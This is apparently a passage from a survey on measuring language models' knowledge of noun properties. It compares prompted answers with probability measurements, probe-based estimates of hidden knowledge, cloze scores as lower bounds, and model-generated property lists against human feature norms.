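BERT can't answer questions, but most newer models can, and asking them is easier than collecting probabilities. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) tested whether the two methods agree. In one experiment, they gave six models the start of a sentence about butterflies, ending in "four large", and measured the probability that the next word was "wings". They then put the same words into three kinds of prompt that asked which word was most likely to come next. Other experiments compared the methods on choosing the more plausible of two endings ("The archer released the arrow" or "The archer released the interview") and on judging which sentences were good English.

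Reading the probabilities nearly always worked best. The less a prompt resembled plain next-word prediction, the less its results correlated with the probabilities. Models also did better when they compared two sentences than when they judged one at a time. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a prompted question isn't conclusive evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

An exception that matters for nouns is the test with the archer, which is about plausibility and so is the closest to noun properties. The two GPT-3.5 models did relatively well on it with one of the question prompts. The study's questions were also unusual because they asked about words and sentences, whereas a model can answer "What are strawberries like?" without reporting on its own predictions. The study used no worked examples and no chat models. In Yang and colleagues' test, GPT-3, the one model asked directly,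 gave a correct first adjective more often than any model that only completed sentences.

Hu and Levy compare the gap to linguists' distinction between competence (what a speaker knows of a language) and performance (how the speaker uses it on a given occasion). They cite the linguist Roni Katzir, who rejects the distinction for language models. Katzir argues that a tired person can recover from a slip, but a model given more time computes the same probabilities, so its errors reflect its competence. This holds for one fixed prompt, but the same RoBERTa-large network did far better on the parts of animals when the prompt began with "Everyone knows that", so its competence can't be equated with its answers to either prompt.

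### Answers that a model never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tried to measure how much a model has learned but doesn't express. They define knowledge by comparing answers. If $C$ is the set of correct answers to a question, $W$ a set of plausible wrong ones, and $S$ any method of scoring answers, then

$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (c, w) \text{ with } S(c) > S(w)}{|C| \times |W|}$$

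where $c$ comes from $C$ and $w$ from $W$. One question asks who makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called B58. With two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, there are eight pairs. The probability that Gemma 2 would write each answer ranked three pairs correctly, for a $K$ of 0.375. Asking the model whether each answer was true gave 0.625. A linear classifier trained on the model's internal vectors ranked all eight correctly.

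The study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, with up to 1,000 different sampled answers for each. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the classifier gave a higher $K$ than any score based on the model's output. The relative gap averaged 40%, but ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer first even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

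The comparison isn't quite fair, because the classifier learned from labelled examples and the output scores didn't. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) argues that most of this hidden knowledge is already in the output. It asked models whether answers were valid and ranked the answers by the difference between the models' scores for "yes" and "no". The ranking scored between 0.887 and 0.980, where 1 is perfect. A trained classifier improved it by 0.076 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but by only 0.008 for one with 8 billion. The models' actual yes-or-no answers were much less reliable, because they switched from "no" to "yes" at the wrong point. The paper also found that ten surface features of the answers predicted correctness at least as well as the classifiers did on new kinds of question. Some of the 40% may therefore come from the wording of the answers.

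Other recent work also suggests that a wrong answer is weak evidence that a model lacks the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tested 13 models and found that the strongest had encoded over 95% of the Wikipedia facts tested. They failed mostly on rare facts and on questions that reversed a fact's usual direction. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), rewarding a model for its rare correct answers made those answers its usual ones. This would be hard to explain if the model had lacked the facts.

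These studies tested encyclopaedic facts. The closest evidence on properties comes from Xu and colleagues, who used LLaMA3-70B's internal vectors to predict how people rate things, such as animals for speed or size. Across 52 combinations of category and feature, the median correlation with people's ratings was 0.82. When the vectors were used to pick the odd one out of three things, errors were most common where people had relied on colour or texture. Xu and colleagues add that the model doesn't necessarily use these vectors when it writes ordinary text.

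$K$ would suit noun properties because it compares correct answers only with wrong ones, so a noun can have several correct answers. But it tends to give high scores. If the three reference answers for "strawberry" rank 2nd, 4th and 20th among 209 adjectives, $K$ is 0.97, while the mean reciprocal rank is 0.267.

### When a cloze score is a lower bound

Petroni and colleagues treated their scores as a lower bound on what a model knows. This holds only if the model rarely succeeds without the knowledge. Let $L$ be the share of nouns for which the model has learned a listed property, $t$ the share of those for which the template brings it out, and $g$ the success rate on all the other nouns, through common adjectives or luck. The expected score is

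$$s = Lt + (1 - Lt)\,g$$

Suppose the template works half the time and $g$ is 20%. A model that has learned a property for 60% of the nouns then scores 44%, so the score is a valid lower bound. But a model that has learned the property for only 20% of the nouns scores 28%, which is too high. The score is therefore more likely to overstate what a model has learned when the model has learned less.

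Accuracy at 10, long lists of reference answers and prompts trained on the norms all raise $g$. Reporting the best of eleven templates also inflates it, while incomplete norms and split adjectives lower it.

So the lower bound is safest for individual nouns. If BERT ranks "red" higher for strawberries than for blueberries, and word counts don't predict the difference, then BERT has learned at least that much about strawberries. A score of 56% on the McRae nouns isn't a lower bound in this sense until someone estimates how many of the successes would have happened with the noun hidden. The same correction applies to $K$ and to trained classifiers.

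### Property lists from newer models

Newer models can do the task that produced the feature norms. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) repeated two such studies with 21 models. The first asked for four properties of each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice". A language model then sorted the properties into four categories. The example in the instructions was "sympathy", with "hug" (something the senses perceive), "friends" (social), "joy" (an internal state or emotion) and "sun" (a verbal association).

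| | People | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal associations | 26.0% | 44.7% | 48.1% | 47.9% |
| Internal states and emotions | 32.5% | 13.5% | 13.5% | 7.6% |
| Correlation with people | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

All 21 models gave more verbal associations and fewer internal states than people did. The last row measures whether models and people gave the same kinds of property for the same nouns. The 0.97 is an estimate of how well two groups of people would agree. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached only 0.38. Larger models weren't reliably closer to people, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 came second.

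Chlapanis and colleagues tried several ways to close the gap. When asked for 12 properties instead of four, the models still listed internal states at about half the human rate or less. Telling the models to write what an ordinary person would think of first raised Claude's correlation from 0.27 to 0.34, while asking them to recall personal experiences lowered all three correlations. Two models trained only to predict text did better than the versions tuned to follow instructions (0.45 against 0.36 for Qwen3 8B), so the tuning probably causes part of the gap.

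The correlations make the gap look somewhat larger than it is. The human estimate assumes that both groups' answers are sorted the same way, but a different coder sorted the models' answers. Even the two researchers who sorted a sample by hand agreed on only 69% of the properties. Using one coder for all the models could also help explain why the models resembled each other more than they resembled people. But these problems can't explain the percentages in the table, because sorting by hand changed them by only about two points.

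The models do better on concrete nouns but still fall far short of people. In the second study, the task was to give five clues that would let a partner guess the word. The models' correlations with people ranged from 0.36 to 0.53 on 119 concrete words, compared with 0.18 to 0.37 on abstract ones. The paper's conclusion that the gap is specific to abstract concepts is too strong, because two groups of people would agree at 0.92 on the concrete words as well.

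A model's list of properties isn't necessarily wrong because it differs from people's lists. When the same 21 models rated how strongly nouns relate to 14 dimensions, including colour, emotion and morality, the best model reached a correlation of 0.76, where people would reach 0.87. On the 93 nouns that appeared in both tasks, the models averaged 78% of the human level when rating and 32% when listing. They had evidently learned much more about what the nouns mean than their lists showed. This fits the results of Suresh and colleagues, who used language models to check properties that people had supplied.

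Ratings can also go wrong, especially in smaller models. Conde, González and colleagues (2025), in *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, found that models matched people better on concreteness and emotional tone than on the senses. People rated "lemon" 4.45 out of 5 for how much they experience it by taste. GPT-4o gave 4.49, but Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters gave 0.01. Gemma has surely processed a lot of text about sour lemons, so the prompt is a more likely cause of the low rating than missing knowledge. Size also helps in the ratings that Chlapanis and colleagues collected, where the correlation for sensory dimensions rose from −0.09 for Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters to 0.70 with 27 billion.

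### What carries over to chat models

Chat models avoid some of BERT's problems. They can write "colourful" even when it is split into several pieces, and a question such as "What colour are most strawberries?" rules out participles like "inflated". The problems with wording and incomplete reference answers remain. Chat models also still repeat answers, and worked examples can make this worse. In the tests of Qwen and Gemma before instruction tuning, examples chosen from one category shifted the models' lists towards that category by six to eight percentage points.

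The gap between listing and checking suggests using both. A researcher can ask for a free list of a strawberry's properties, then ask separately about each candidate adjective: "Are most strawberries red?" The candidates should include false ones, such as "blue", because a model that says yes to everything would otherwise get a perfect score. It is better to rank the adjectives by

$$m(n, a) = \log P(\text{yes} \mid n, a) - \log P(\text{no} \mid n, a)$$

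than to count the answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $m$ is 4 for "red", 3 for "sweet" and 1 for "blue". The model answers "yes" all three times, but it ranks the adjectives correctly, and moving the threshold from 0 to 2 makes its answers right as well. The researcher should choose the threshold on separate nouns. Conde and colleagues similarly found that averaging a model's possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, generally matched people better than taking the single most probable rating.

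Both calculations need probabilities, which companies often don't provide for their closed models. OpenAI restricted access to them for one GPT-3.5 model two days before Hu and Levy's paper was accepted. Without probabilities, a researcher can run the same prompt many times and count the answers, but this has the same weakness as asking people to fill in the blank. A property the model rarely produces may never appear, and the researcher then can't tell it apart from one the model never learned.
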